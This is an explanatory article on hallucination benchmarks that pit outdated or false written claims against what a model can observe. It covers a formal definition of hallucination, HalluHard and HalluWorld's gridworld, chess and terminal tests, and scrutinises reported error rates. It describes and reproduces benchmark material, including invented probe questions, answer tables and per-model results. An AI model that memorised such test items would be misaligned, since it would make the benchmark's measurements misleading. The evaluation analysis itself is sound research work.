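# Hallucination benchmarks in which outdated information conflicts with what a model can observe

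## What these benchmarks measure, and how they differ from fixed question sets

A language model hallucinates, in the common use of the word, when it produces a fluent statement that is untrue. Researchers use benchmarks, standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to measure how often this happens, and most of these benchmarks consist of questions about the real world. In a newer kind of test, researchers put the model in a small simulated world, plant an outdated or plainly wrong written claim there, and ask about something the model can observe in that world.

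The simplest such scene has two rooms and one key. A notice board reads "The key is in the north room", but the agent is in the south room with the key in front of it. A person in the room would see where the key is. But a language model receives both the notice and the contents of the room as lines in the same prompt, such as "notice board: the key is in the north room" followed by "visible objects: key, two steps ahead". The tester checks which line the model relies on.

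In these benchmarks, an agent is a language model that works in a loop. A program sends the model a description of its situation, the model replies with an action such as "move forward" or "pick up", and the program carries out the action and sends back a new description. The worlds are often gridworlds, which are flat maps of square cells that hold walls, doors, keys and balls. A program called a serializer turns the state of the map into the text that the model reads. At a chosen step, the tester asks the model a question with a known answer, called a probe. The hallucination rate is the share of probes that a model gets wrong. A level is one designed scenario, with its map, written claims and probes.

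The notice on the board could be wrong in two ways. It may be stale, meaning that the key was in the north room when someone wrote the notice but somebody has since carried it south. Or it may have been false from the start because the key was never in the north room. An agent that considers only the present cannot tell these cases apart, since both notices conflict with the visible key in the same way. But a stale notice is still evidence about the past, and a reader who knows what has happened since can often use it to work out the present, which isn't possible with a false notice. Stale text can therefore be used to test whether a model updates an old claim, while false text can only be used to test whether it rejects one.

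### A definition with its assumptions spelled out

Counting hallucinations in such a scene requires deciding what counts as the truth, and researchers have not agreed on this. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (first posted December 2025, revised June 2026), Liu, Gangal and colleagues give the example of a model that reads a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is a fictional character and has no real address. A researcher who works on summarisation might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general question answering might not, because the answer is correct. Liu and colleagues trace the disagreement to assumptions that most benchmark designers leave unstated, and their definition allows for each of these assumptions.

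It starts from a reference world, W = (S, H, R). Here S is the set of states the world could be in, H is the set of possible histories (instructions, dialogue, logs of past actions), and R is a set of rules that determine which combinations of state and history can occur. A view function V fixes how much of W reaches the model. A conflict policy P settles which source wins when sources in that view disagree, for instance "the database overrides the prompt". A truth function T then takes the input x and a single claim c and returns one of three values: true, false or unknown. To judge an output y, the tester breaks it into its separate factual claims, C(y), and applies this rule:

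y hallucinates with respect to (W, P) if and only if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y).

In the scene with the key, S contains the four possible arrangements of the key and the agent across the two rooms. H contains the tester's question, the notice on the board and the log of everything that has moved. R contains the rules that there is only one key and that it stays where it is unless someone carries it. The view contains only the notice and the contents of the south room. P is the rule that what the agent sees overrides what it reads. T returns true for "the key is in the south room" and false for "the key is in the north room". It returns unknown for "the author of the notice was careless", since W contains no facts about the author. Suppose the notice is outdated and the model replies, "The key is in the south room. It has always been there." The first sentence is true,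 but the second is false because the log includes the key's move. The whole output counts as a hallucination if it contains even one false claim.

If P changes so that the board overrides what the agent sees, T returns false for "the key is in the south room", and the model's reply, which was correct under the old policy, becomes a hallucination. The rooms, the board, the view and the reply are all unchanged. An exercise might use this policy when the model has to report what an official register records, regardless of what is actually on the shelves.

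The flip looks artificial in a gridworld because the simulator keeps the key's position in memory, so the state alone determines where the key is. The policy "trust what you see" agrees with that state only because the simulator never shows the agent anything wrong. P matters more when nobody has access to the state, for example when two documents disagree about a company's revenue. Liu and colleagues concede that the choice of policy may be subjective in such cases, but they ask designers to write it down.

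The definition also excludes several failures that people often call hallucination. If the agent correctly reports that the key is in the south room but walks north to fetch it, the error is in its plan, not its belief. If it replies "I can't tell" when the key is visible, it has made no false claim about the key. According to Liu and colleagues, Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that models guess because the later stages of training grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", which would make hallucination mainly a problem of misplaced confidence. Liu and colleagues reply that abstention only suppresses the false statement, because an agent whose picture of a web page lacks the Submit button will still fail to submit the form even if it admits that it is unsure.

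### Questions with an answer key, and documents that contradict memory

Most hallucination tests use fixed questions with an answer key. In the terms above, an answer key is the special case in which W never changes and T only checks whether an answer is in the accepted set. This works well for a question such as who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, but poorly for "can the agent see the key?", because the answer depends on which doors the agent has opened so far.

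Designers of fixed question sets may deliberately exclude questions whose answers change. SimpleQA, a 2024 set of short factual questions, requires that "reference answers should not change over time" (quoted in *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026). This rule makes scoring easy, but it means the benchmark doesn't test for outdated information. Such questions also become less useful as models improve. *HalluHard* cites an accuracy of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5-thinking with web search, and an estimated 3% of the benchmark is itself in error, which leaves little room to measure further improvement.

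HalluLens, which Bang and colleagues published in 2025, instead tests whether a model's statements agree with its training data. Outsiders can't easily check that data, so Bang and colleagues built the tasks from Wikipedia articles, assuming that most leading models have trained on Wikipedia. Fan and colleagues object that a model may have learned a fact elsewhere, so a conflict with Wikipedia does not prove a conflict with the training data.

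HalluHard is a benchmark meant to stay difficult. It starts from 950 questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model simulates the user and generates two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns, and the model under test must cite sources for its factual claims. Outside programming, an automatic judge extracts individual claims, searches the web, opens the cited pages and PDFs, and checks whether the source exists and supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. For programming, the judge checks the whole response for packages or functions that do not exist.

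The lowest average hallucination rate that Fan and colleagues reported in February 2026 was 30.2%, for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search. Without search, the same model's rate was 60.0%. GPT-5.2-thinking with search had a rate of 38.2%, and GPT-5-nano, the smallest of the GPT-5 models, had a rate of 85.1%. Search made invented references fairly rare on the research questions, where they affected 7.0% of claims for Opus 4.5 and 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Claims that the cited source did not support remained common, at 29.5% for Opus 4.5 and 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking.

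In HalluHard, Fan and colleagues count an output as a hallucination if neither the model's own knowledge nor the documents in the prompt support it. They treat stale training data and faulty reasoning as separate kinds of failure. In the two-room example, the answer "the key is in the north room" is not a hallucination on a literal reading of this definition, because the notice is a document in the prompt and supports it. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, with a policy that puts observation first, the same answer is clearly a hallucination. A low hallucination rate on HalluHard therefore gives little reason to expect a low rate on the notice-board test.

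Retrieval tests come closer, because they give the model a document that contradicts what it learned in training and check which of the two prevails. ConflictBank (Su and colleagues, 2024) is one example. In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) note that this work is limited for their purposes because the supplied evidence makes up the entire reference world, with no hidden state behind it. Their paper on the definition of hallucination gives an example of a retrieval test. A user states that Freedonia lies on the east coast above New York and asks for its capital, but the retrieved encyclopedia entry describes Freedonia as a fictional country from a 1933 film, with no capital. Under the policy Liu and colleagues set, retrieved documents override both memory and the rest of the prompt, so a model that answers "Freedstadt" hallucinates.

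A model that always deferred to the document in front of it would get full marks under that policy, but it would fail in the two rooms, where that document is the notice. Retrieval tests set one record against another and give the model nothing like the visible key, since there is no current scene to check either record against.

The table lists what the designers of each kind of test settle before the model sees a question.

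| Kind of test | What is true | What the model sees | Which moment | Which source wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with an answer key | The key, or an encyclopedia article | The question, sometimes also the web | A single one, chosen so that answers stay put | The key, over the model's memory |
| Cited answers with a web-based judge | Whatever the judge can find and read | The conversation so far, sometimes also the web | The day of the judge's search | The cited source |
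| Documents against memory | The supplied documents | The question and the documents | None in particular | Usually the documents |
| Simulated worlds | The state that the program holds | As much as the tester lets through | Any step the tester picks | Whichever the tester names |

### HalluWorld, and what a simulator buys

HalluWorld, which Liu and colleagues released in May 2026, applies the definition in three domains. The gridworld part has 33 hand-made levels and 839 probes. The chess part has 350 probes, seven kinds of question on 50 positions each. The terminal part has 529 probes about recorded sessions in which an agent used Linux commands to complete one of 110 software tasks. The probes fall into five categories. Perceptual probes ask about the current observation, such as the number of blue balls in sight. Memory probes ask about earlier observations, and causal probes ask what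 an action or a mechanism would bring about. Uncertainty probes test whether the model will answer "can't determine" when the evidence is insufficient; chess has none, because the whole board is visible. Compound probes combine these demands, for example over a tour of eight zones. In the main runs the models read recorded observations, but in a further experiment they answer while moving through the world. Where a notice board or signpost disagrees with what the agent has observed, the benchmark treats the observation as correct. The paper states this policy in a footnote, which doesn't establish whether the models were told about it.

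The main advantage of a simulator is that nobody has to judge the answers. For HalluHard, two graduate annotators needed about ten hours to label roughly 120 claims, because they first had to understand the papers behind them. The automatic judge agreed with their consensus on whether a source supported a claim 87.9% of the time, while the two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The judge also counts a citation as a hallucination if it cannot locate the source, so a page that has gone offline would presumably count against the model. A simulator avoids these problems because it stores the position of every object and can check answers against those positions.

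This is true of the gridworld and chess, but less so of the terminal sessions, where Liu and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.4, write the questions and expected answers from records of how the files had changed. GPT-5.4 also rated each question for answerability and difficulty, and the team kept those with the top mark for answerability and a high one for difficulty. Fixed rules then score responses against the expected answers.

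A simulator can also produce situations that are not in any model's training data. In the chess part, Liu and colleagues take a position from the puzzle collection of the website Lichess and play 14 random legal moves before asking the model anything, which makes memorised openings much less useful. The gridworld offers less novelty, because only two of its levels vary from run to run. The team has also put its code and data online, so a later model could train on them. New levels would help protect against this, and they are easy to make. HalluWorld includes a level editor, and the team reports building one new level in under eight minutes.

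These benchmarks also let researchers change one thing while holding the rest constant. Fixed question sets allow this to a limited extent. For example, when Fan and colleagues turned on web search, they changed what the model could observe without changing the facts. But researchers can't reverse a court ruling halfway through a test to see whether the model adjusts. In HalluWorld, two causal levels share a layout but differ in whether a mechanism's effect lasts or reverts when its trigger goes away. Liu and colleagues ran each level with and without a notice board, which lets readers separate the effect of the board from that of the mechanism.

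The serializer can also be changed, so the model can receive the same room as a list of objects or as a map drawn in letters and symbols. GPT-4o-mini answered 18.8% of gridworld probes wrongly from lists and 39.5% from maps. This gap probably differs somewhat from the true effect of format, because several levels exist only as lists. A clean comparison would use only the levels that exist in both forms.

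The scores are cruder than the definition behind them. Liu and colleagues compute the hallucination rate by comparing each answer with a stored one, so every mismatch counts as a hallucination. In one of their examples, GPT-4o reports 15 blue balls where there are 14, an error that Fan and colleagues would more likely classify as faulty reasoning. In uncertainty probes where the right reply is "can't determine", HalluWorld marks a definite answer wrong, although the truth function might return unknown for that answer rather than false. One could argue that the answer is still a hallucination because it implies that the evidence suffices. Still, it is safest to read the rate as the share of wrong answers and to look at the individual levels for what went wrong.

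This control makes the tests less realistic. A map of coloured balls and keys resembles no workplace, which is partly deliberate, since little like it appears in training data. The notice boards are also unrealistic because their text appears in every observation, wherever the agent stands, whereas a person reads a notice once and walks on. The terminal sessions are the most realistic of the three domains, but Liu and colleagues admit that the sessions' complexity and noise make it harder to isolate why a model failed.

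Results on the uncertainty probes suggest how much the simplification matters. In the gridworld, these probes are the easiest category for most models, and GPT-5.5 with reasoning on gets 0.1% of them wrong. In the terminal sessions they are the hardest, and the same model gets 23.1% wrong. A reader who saw only the gridworld figure could wrongly conclude that GPT-5.5 reliably withholds answers when it should.

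## A notice board that has gone out of date: the River Field level

River Field is the HalluWorld level in which a written claim starts out true and becomes outdated. A river carries objects east at a fixed rate, and a notice board lists where they were at step 0. The tester asks about the objects after 3, 6 or 9 steps, each of which is a separate level. By step 9, one object has also dried. The board's text never changes, so it falls further out of date as the objects drift.

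Liu and colleagues call this board stale in their list of levels but accurate in their description of the notice-board object. The labels are compatible because the board correctly lists the objects' positions at step 0. A model can therefore work out where an object is now from its starting position, the speed of the river and the number of steps that have passed.

### Following one object downstream

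Liu and colleagues describe the rules of the river but do not print the map or the prompt for this level, so the following map is only an illustration. The river fills columns 1 to 8 and moves everything in it one column east per step. Column 9 is the bank, where objects come to rest. At step 0, a grey key is floating in column 2 and a blue ball in column 5 of the next row. The board records both positions.

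While an object is in the water, its column after t steps is x(t) = x(0) + vt, where x(0) is its starting column and v is the speed of the river. The key is therefore in column 3 after one step, column 4 after two and column 5 after three. It reaches column 8 at step 6 and the bank at step 7, where the river no longer carries it. The ball starts further east and reaches the bank at step 4.

Drying follows a separate rule. In HalluWorld, an object is dry, wet or soaked, and a counter tracks how many more steps the object will stay wet. The counter drops by one for each step out of the river and resets if the object goes back in. If the counter starts at four, the ball is dry by step 8, while the key would stay wet until step 11. At step 9, the ball is dry and the key is still wet, as in the real level. To get this right, a model has to know where the river ends as well as how fast it flows.

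The real level has presence questions, which ask whether something is there, count questions, which ask how many there are, and state questions, which ask about an attribute. None asks for a coordinate. The table shows one invented question of each type, the answer the board suggests, and the correct answer at each step.

| Question | Answer from the board | Step 3 | Step 6 | Step 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
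| Is the key in column 8? | No | No | Yes | No |
| How many objects are in the river? | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Is the ball wet or dry? | Wet | Wet | Wet | Dry |

A model that copied its answers from the board would get every question right at step 3, two wrong at step 6 and two wrong at step 9. It would get the question about the key wrong only at step 6, because by step 9 the key has left column 8 and "no" is correct again. An older board doesn't always produce more wrong answers, and the number of wrong answers also depends on which questions the tester chooses.

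### What the model sees besides the board

River Field tests different things depending on whether the model can see the river when the tester asks the question. If the prompt lists "key, column 8" among the visible objects, the model only has to read that line and ignore the board, as in the scene with the two rooms. If the river is out of sight, the board may be the model's best evidence, and the mistake would be to treat an old position as the current one.

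Liu and colleagues write that models rely on the outdated notice board instead of computing current positions from the elapsed steps. Models would not need to compute these positions if the prompt listed them. Liu and colleagues also class River Field as a memory level, not a perceptual one. The outdated board therefore most likely conflicts with what a model can infer, not with what it sees directly.

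The format of the prompt leaves some doubt about this. HalluWorld has three serializers. The symbolic one lists the objects and uses about 40 tokens (words or parts of words) per step, while the grid one draws the map and uses about 150. The main River Field results come from the memory format, which Liu and colleagues describe as the list and the map combined, plus earlier observations. But they also give its length as about 80 tokens per step, and a format that contained the map could hardly be shorter than the map alone.

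An example of the memory format from another level opens with a few sentences about what the agent has done so far, such as moving a boulder and picking up the key underneath, and then gives the agent's current field of view. If River Field's prompts follow this pattern, the model would see the current positions of any objects in view and would need the inference only for objects out of view.

Wrongly placing the key in column 2 would reveal little about a model's trust in the board if the prompt included neither the river's speed nor earlier observations from which the model could work it out. The error would still be a hallucination by Liu and colleagues' standard, which counts false claims even when the model had no access to the relevant facts, such as naming the wrong Nobel laureate from memory with no documents to consult. Claude Opus 4.6 made no errors at six steps, so the prompt probably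 contains enough information, at least for those questions.

The notice board gives the key's old position, which is wrong at step 6 because the river has moved the key under the rules of the reference world. HalluWorld's conflict policy, under which an agent's observations override a notice board, doesn't settle what is true here, because an observation from step 0 would agree with the board. Liu and colleagues conclude from the benchmark as a whole that models consistently rely on written testimony over direct observation. If the objects in River Field are out of sight, this level can't support that conclusion, because nothing the model currently sees contradicts the board.

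### How researchers build and score a level

Liu and colleagues built their gridworlds on MiniGrid, a software library for two-dimensional environments in which an agent pursues a goal. *Minigrid & Miniworld*, by Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, presents the library alongside a three-dimensional counterpart. HalluWorld adds its own objects, including a river tile with a direction and a speed. The notice board is a simpler object that holds text the designer writes in advance.

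To make a new level, a researcher starts with the level editor, which runs in a web browser or a terminal. They place walls, water, keys and boards on a grid and set properties such as the colour of a door or the wording of a notice. The editor checks that the map is valid, for example that walls surround it. It then saves the map as a plain text file with the agent's starting position and the size of its field of view.

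Next, the researcher opens the trajectory recorder and walks the agent through the level with the keyboard. One panel shows the entire map, including anything hidden from the agent, while another shows the text that a model would receive in the memory format. At any step, the researcher can add a probe by choosing its type and entering a question and the correct answer. The recorder saves the probes, the sequence of actions, the level file and the seed, a number that determines any random choices in the simulation.

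To test a model, another program replays the same actions in the same level from the same seed, so the world is in the same state at each step for every model. At each probe, the program sends the model the observation, the history so far and the question, then compares the reply with the stored answer.

To add correct answers to the system, a programmer can write a new type of probe that reads them directly from the simulator, or a person using the recorder can look at the full map and type them in. Typing is quicker for a single question but leaves room for mistakes. For another level, Liu and colleagues write in their list of levels that a flood puts out a fire at step 4, but in their walkthrough they write that this happens at step 14. If a slip like this got into a stored answer, the program would mark a correct reply as a hallucination.

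River Field's three types of question also don't let a model express uncertainty. In their paper on the definition, Liu and colleagues say that a tester should not treat "X is likely true" as the same claim as "X is true". But a model that infers the key is probably in column 8 must still answer "yes" or "no", and the program scores an uncertain guess the same as a confident one.

### Error rates after six and nine steps

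Liu and colleagues report River Field rates in a table of the benchmark's 12 hardest combinations of level and format. The table has 15 rows for 13 models because Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each appear twice, with and without thinking (reasoning before the answer). Ten of those rows appear below.

| Model | Wrong after 6 steps | Wrong after 9 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 5.0% |
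| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, thinking | 17.7% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5, thinking | 10.0% | 22.9% |
| o3 | 4.3% | 14.3% |
| o3-mini | 1.4% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o | 18.6% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.4% | 10.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 36.7% | 33.3% |

The error rate doesn't rise steadily as the board gets older. From six steps to nine, it rises in seven of the full table's 15 rows and falls in eight, and the average across all rows falls from 16.7% to 14.0%. This doesn't show that the models ignored the board, because a copied answer can become correct again, as with the key in column 8.

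Opus does better at six steps than at nine, and Sonnet does the reverse, with or without thinking. The most natural explanation is that different questions are hard for different models. Liu and colleagues describe the objects' positions at six steps as "maximally ambiguous", while the nine-step version adds the question of what has dried. The two versions therefore differ in more than the age of the board, and either could be harder for a given model.

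Liu and colleagues do not print separate results for the freshest board, the three-step version, so there is no rate to compare these with. That version is not in the hard set, which they define as combinations on which at least five models got 20% or more of the probes wrong. The nine-step version is in the set, although in the printed table only GPT-5.5, GPT-4o and Kimi K2.6 got at least 20% of its probes wrong. Liu and colleagues may have chosen the set from an earlier round of results.

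Category averages don't show how hard River Field is for some models. GPT-5.5 gets 5.9% of all memory probes wrong, well below its error rate on either of these two versions. Kimi K2.6 gets 6.2% of all memory probes wrong, but about a third of the River Field ones. Each answer counts equally in these averages, so levels with more answers carry more weight.

### How many answers lie behind the rates

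HalluWorld has 839 gridworld probes, an average of about 25 per level, but Liu and colleagues do not give a count for each level. The River Field rates may be out of 70, since both rates for nine of the 13 models correspond to a whole number of errors at that total. For example, o3-mini's 1.4% would be one error, and GPT-5.5's two rates would be 7 and 16 errors.

The 70 answers could come from seven questions that each model answered ten times. The perceptual level Dense Array has four questions in its printed example and runs with ten different seeds, and all its rates are consistent with a total of 40 answers. Applying the same pattern to River Field is only a guess, because Liu and colleagues mention ten seeds only for levels that vary from run to run, and River Field isn't one of them.

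The guess would explain why six models have nine-step error rates of either 14.3% or 15.7%, which is 10 or 11 errors out of 70. A model that always missed the same one of the seven questions would make 10 errors. GPT-4o's 28.6% would correspond to missing two questions every time. The question about the dried object is an obvious candidate for the one the models miss, but confirming that would require the individual answers.

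If this is right, the rates are less precise than they look. Liu and colleagues set the randomness of the models' replies to zero wherever a model allowed it, so repeating a question would add little information. Even with 70 independent answers, the 95% confidence intervals for GPT-5.5 would overlap, at roughly 5% to 19% for six steps and 15% to 34% for nine. With only seven distinct questions, a single question could easily account for the difference.

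The nonzero rates for the Claude models and Kimi K2.6 do not all correspond to a whole number of errors out of 70, so these models may have fewer than 70 valid answers. Opus's 5.0% without thinking could be as little as one error in 20 answers, and Sonnet's 20.8% could be five in 24. Ranking models on River Field alone would therefore be unreliable.

### Whether the models copied the board

A model can get a River Field question wrong without relying too much on the board. It might miscount the steps, make an arithmetic error or overlook the rule that objects stop at the bank. Suppose one model places the key in column 2 at step 6 because the board lists it there, while another calculates the position but miscounts by one and gets column 7. Asked whether the key is in column 8, both answer "no", so the score doesn't distinguish the two mistakes.

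Liu and colleagues state that models fall back on the board, but they do not print any River Field replies or report how many wrong answers match the board. The claim also can't apply equally to every model, since o3, o3-mini, o4-mini and Opus 4.6 all had error rates below 5% at six steps. Some of the weaker results may have occurred because models without thinking had at most 256 tokens for a reply, which left little room to reason. But Opus 4.6 made no errors at six steps under the same limit.

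Two changes to the level would help show what causes the errors. The tester could ask for the key's column, so that "2" would point to the board and "7" to a miscalculation. The tester could also remove the board but leave the starting positions in the record of earlier observations. If errors then fell, the board itself would be part of the problem, but if they stayed the same, the model would more likely be having trouble tracking the objects. Liu and colleagues made this kind of comparison for two causal levels, where the board gives the rules of a puzzle, but they report none for River Field.

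Liu and colleagues also compared formats in the experiment with moving agents, but this comparison offers weaker evidence. On River Field, the error rate was 4.6 percentage points lower with the drawn map than with the memory format, perhaps because the map made current positions easier to see and reduced the need to calculate them. The agent's path could also differ between formats, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the map.

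No HalluWorld results appear to be available for models released after May 2026. A February 2026 version of the project page, DegenAI Labs' *hallu world*, gives the definition and the plan for simulated benchmarks but has no leaderboard. The River Field rates therefore cover only models from spring 2026 and earlier, and newer models may do better or fail on different questions.

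## Wrong or outdated records in chess and terminal sessions

A model can also encounter unreliable records in the chess and terminal parts of HalluWorld, which have no notice boards. In chess, the record is a line of text that puts two pieces on the wrong squares, so it was never true. In the terminal sessions, files and messages go out of date as an agent edits and reruns its scripts, without anyone planting a false record.

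### A chess position described twice

Chess programs often store a position as a FEN string, a single line that lists the pieces row by row from the top of the board. Capital letters stand for white pieces, small letters for black ones, and digits for runs of empty squares. In python-chess, a chess software library, the starting position is `rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/8/8/PPPPPPPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq - 0 1`. The "w" means White moves next, and the remaining characters cover castling, en passant captures and move counts.

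Liu and colleagues ran the chess questions under two conditions. In one, the model gets no FEN string and has to rely on a board drawn in letters and dots. In the other, the tester adds a FEN string in which two pieces are swapped. The paper does not print a swapped string, so the position below is invented.

```
8  . . . . . . k .
7  . . . . . . . .
6  . . . . . . . .
5  . . . p . . . .
4  . . . . . . . .
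3  . . . . . . . .
2  . . . . . . . .
1  B . . R . . K .
   a b c d e f g h
```

The correct FEN for this board is `6k1/8/8/3p4/8/8/8/B2R2K1 w - - 0 1`. Swapping White's bishop and rook changes the last row from `B2R2K1` to `R2B2K1`. On the drawn board, the rook on d1 has a clear path up the file and can take the black pawn on d5. In the swapped FEN, the rook is on a1 and the bishop is on d1, and neither can take the pawn. If the tester asks whether White can capture it, the right answer is "yes", but a model that relied on the swapped FEN would answer "no".

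Some questions have the same answer for the drawn board and the swapped FEN. For example, Black's king is not in check in either position. Liu and colleagues do not report how many questions have different answers for the two, so the error rates below may understate how often a model follows the FEN on those questions.

Five of the seven kinds of chess question include the drawn board. Three of these are about the current position: whether one side can legally capture a given piece, whether an attacked piece has a defender, and whether a piece is hanging (attacked and undefended). Many of the capture questions with the answer "no" involve a pinned piece, which can't move without exposing its own king. For the other two kinds, the model must imagine one or two moves and then work out whether a king would be in check, or how many pieces would have lost all their defenders.

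The remaining two kinds of probe have no drawn board. In one, the model reads a list of 25 to 88 moves and counts the captures. In the other, the legal-move probe, it reads a game of more than 40 moves and must reply with one legal move for the side whose turn it is. Liu and colleagues' paper on the definition uses chess as a worked example, with the position as the state of the world and the moves so far as its history. In those terms, both probes give the model the history without the state.

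### Where the swapped record did harm

Each model had about 348 scored answers to the chess questions. GPT-5.5 with thinking got 0.3% wrong without a FEN (1 error) and 4.0% wrong with the swapped FEN (14 errors). The error rate for o3 rose from 2.0% to 6.0% (7 errors to 21), while GPT-4o's fell from 62.9% to 57.8% (219 errors to 201). Chance could hardly explain GPT-5.5's rise, but it could explain smaller ones, such as GPT-5.4's from 9 errors to 14.

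The next table shows the questions that come with a drawn board separately from the legal-move probe. The drawn-board figures combine Liu and colleagues' perceptual and causal results, weighted by the number of questions.

| Model | Drawn board, no FEN | Drawn board, swapped FEN | Legal move, no FEN | Legal move, swapped FEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, thinking | 0.4% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
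| o3 | 1.2% | 7.2% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| o3-mini | 16.4% | 25.2% | 28.0% | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, thinking | 24.0% | 29.6% | 10.0% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4o | 52.0% | 54.4% | 90.0% | 46.0% |
| GLM-5 | 44.0% | 41.2% | 94.0% | 38.0% |

All 13 of GPT-5.5's additional errors are on questions where it could see the board. The error rate on these questions rises in 14 of the 18 rows of the full results. The change is small for many of the weaker models, perhaps because they could barely read the board anyway. The three kinds of question about the current position have yes-or-no answers, and GPT-4o got 51.3% of them wrong without a FEN, about the rate expected from guessing, so a misleading record couldn't make it do much worse.

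GPT-4o's overall improvement comes from the legal-move probe, where its errors fell from 45 to 23 out of 50. On the other questions combined, it made slightly more errors with the swapped FEN than without one.

Liu and colleagues print one example of the legal-move probe. The prompt contains 54 numbered moves, from "1. b3 Nh6" to "54. Kd2 Re4", and an instruction to give exactly one legal move. Only five replies count as correct, all of them moves by the white king. The example contains no board or FEN, and Liu and colleagues don't state whether they add the swapped FEN to this probe in the second condition.

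The results suggest that the tester does add the FEN with two pieces swapped to the prompt. Otherwise the model would read the same kind of prompt in both conditions, and there would be no obvious reason for GPT-4o's error rate to halve or for GLM-5's to fall from 94% to 38%. A model given this FEN no longer has to replay the whole game, and because every other piece is on the right square, most moves that look legal in the FEN are legal in the actual position.

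The same string could therefore mislead a model that can see a correct board and help one that has only a list of moves. Similarly, the notice board in River Field can be useful evidence when the river is out of sight. The string did not help every model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with thinking went from 10% to 26% on the legal-move probe. It could usually work out the position from the moves alone, so it had less to gain from a faulty string.

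Scores on the capture-counting probe changed much less, and GPT-4o's fell from 91.7% to 87.5%. The printed example starts in the middle of a game, with a bishop taking a piece on c5. In a sequence like that, even a correct FEN of the final position would not show how many pieces had been captured, because the starting number isn't given.

### The missing condition with a correct FEN

Liu and colleagues describe the swapped FEN as a test of whether models "over-trust corrupted auxiliary metadata even with a visible board". But they compare a wrong FEN with no FEN and report no condition with a correct one, so their results can't separate the effect of the error from the effect of adding a second description of the board to the prompt.

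A correct FEN probably wouldn't have lowered GPT-5.5's score much, because it would have agreed with the drawn board. If so, most of the model's additional errors do come from the swap. The lack of a correct-FEN condition matters more for the weaker models. A correct FEN might have helped them a good deal, in which case a small change in their scores with the swapped FEN could be the net result of a gain from the extra description and a loss from the error in it.

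Whether the drawn board counts as an observation is also debatable. Both the drawing and the FEN reach the model as text and describe the current position. The drawing is correct because the designers chose to corrupt the FEN. A chess player given both without explanation might well trust the FEN, since it is the standard format for recording a position exactly. A model that answers from the FEN is wrong about the actual game, but this is a less clear case of misplaced trust than ignoring a key in plain sight.

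### How the terminal questions came about

In the terminal part of HalluWorld, the conflicts arise from ordinary software work. The 529 questions come from 132 recorded sessions in which GPT-4o-mini attempted tasks from Terminal-Bench, a collection of difficult command-line jobs for agents. Liu and colleagues chose an older, smaller model because they expected it to be less methodical and to leave longer, messier logs in which important evidence would be hidden, outdated or contradicted.

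While the agent worked, another program recorded every command, the folder it ran in, its output and the screen contents before and after. The program also took snapshots of relevant files, including their modification times and hashes (short codes that change when the contents do). GPT-5.4 then wrote questions and answers from these records. GPT-4o-mini never saw the questions during the sessions, so they couldn't affect what it did.

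The model reads the log up to a chosen command and answers in a fixed format, such as "outcome=ok" or "outcome=fail". If the log is longer than 60,000 characters, the tester cuts out the middle. This could remove a newer value but leave the old one, so that the model could not know the value had changed. Liu and colleagues do not report how many questions the cuts affected.

They sort the questions by which of five kinds of mistake each is meant to provoke. The largest group, with 187 questions, tests for stale memory, which they define as relying on an old value after the terminal has shown a newer one. Another 110 require the model to connect different parts of the log. Of the rest, 107 test whether it gives a definite answer without enough evidence, 104 test whether it names the wrong cause, and 21 test whether it describes software from memory instead of from what happened in the session.

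### A results file with an old setting

One of the printed examples comes from a task about LoRA, a method of adapting a large model by training a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. The agent writes a Python script that configures the adapter with the setting "alpha=16". The first run fails because the line breaks in the script are written out as characters, and the agent corrects them. The next run fails because the library doesn't accept a setting called "alpha". The agent deletes the setting and runs the script again, and it produces an adapter and a results file.

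The results still list alpha as 16, along with two other settings. The agent removed alpha from the line that configures the adapter, but not from the part of the script that reports the settings. One of the questions is about what kind of mismatch this is. A model that relied on the results would conclude that the run used an alpha of 16, although the library had rejected that setting and the final configuration did not include it.

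Trusting the newest output would not help here. The results file was created after the agent deleted the setting, so it is one of the newest files in the session, but it contains an outdated value. To find the error, the model has to compare the file with the code that produced it.

The adapter file is misleading in another way, because its existence suggests that the agent trained something. The script only loads the training data to count the examples, then saves the adapter without any training. One question is whether the final weights contain updates from the training data, and the correct answer is that the evidence contradicts this. Another is which output depends on the data at all. The answer is the results file, which is informative about the data even though it is wrong about alpha.

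### Errors on memory and uncertainty questions

The table gives error rates for a selection of models. The memory and uncertainty columns cover 108 and 104 questions respectively.

| Model | Output limit in tokens | Memory | Uncertainty | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, thinking | 16,384 | 2.8% | 23.1% | 5.9% |
| o3 | 16,384 | 5.6% | 23.1% | 10.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking | 16,384 | 10.2% | 39.4% | 15.7% |
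| GLM-5 | 256 | 21.3% | 33.7% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4o | 256 | 34.3% | 47.1% | 38.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 256 | 57.4% | 53.8% | 51.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 256 | 49.1% | 73.1% | 56.5% |

GPT-5.5 missed only three memory questions, while GPT-4o-mini missed more than half of those about sessions it had produced itself. Part of the gap comes from the test, which gave thinking models 64 times as much room for output. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the gap as an upper bound on the real difference in ability.

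The token limit may also have cut some replies short. A model that ran out of tokens before giving its answer in the required format would presumably be scored as making an error, even though it had made no false claim. This might partly explain why Kimi K2.6, a fairly recent model, did worse overall than GPT-4o-mini. The paper doesn't report how many replies were unfinished, so readers can't tell whether this happened.

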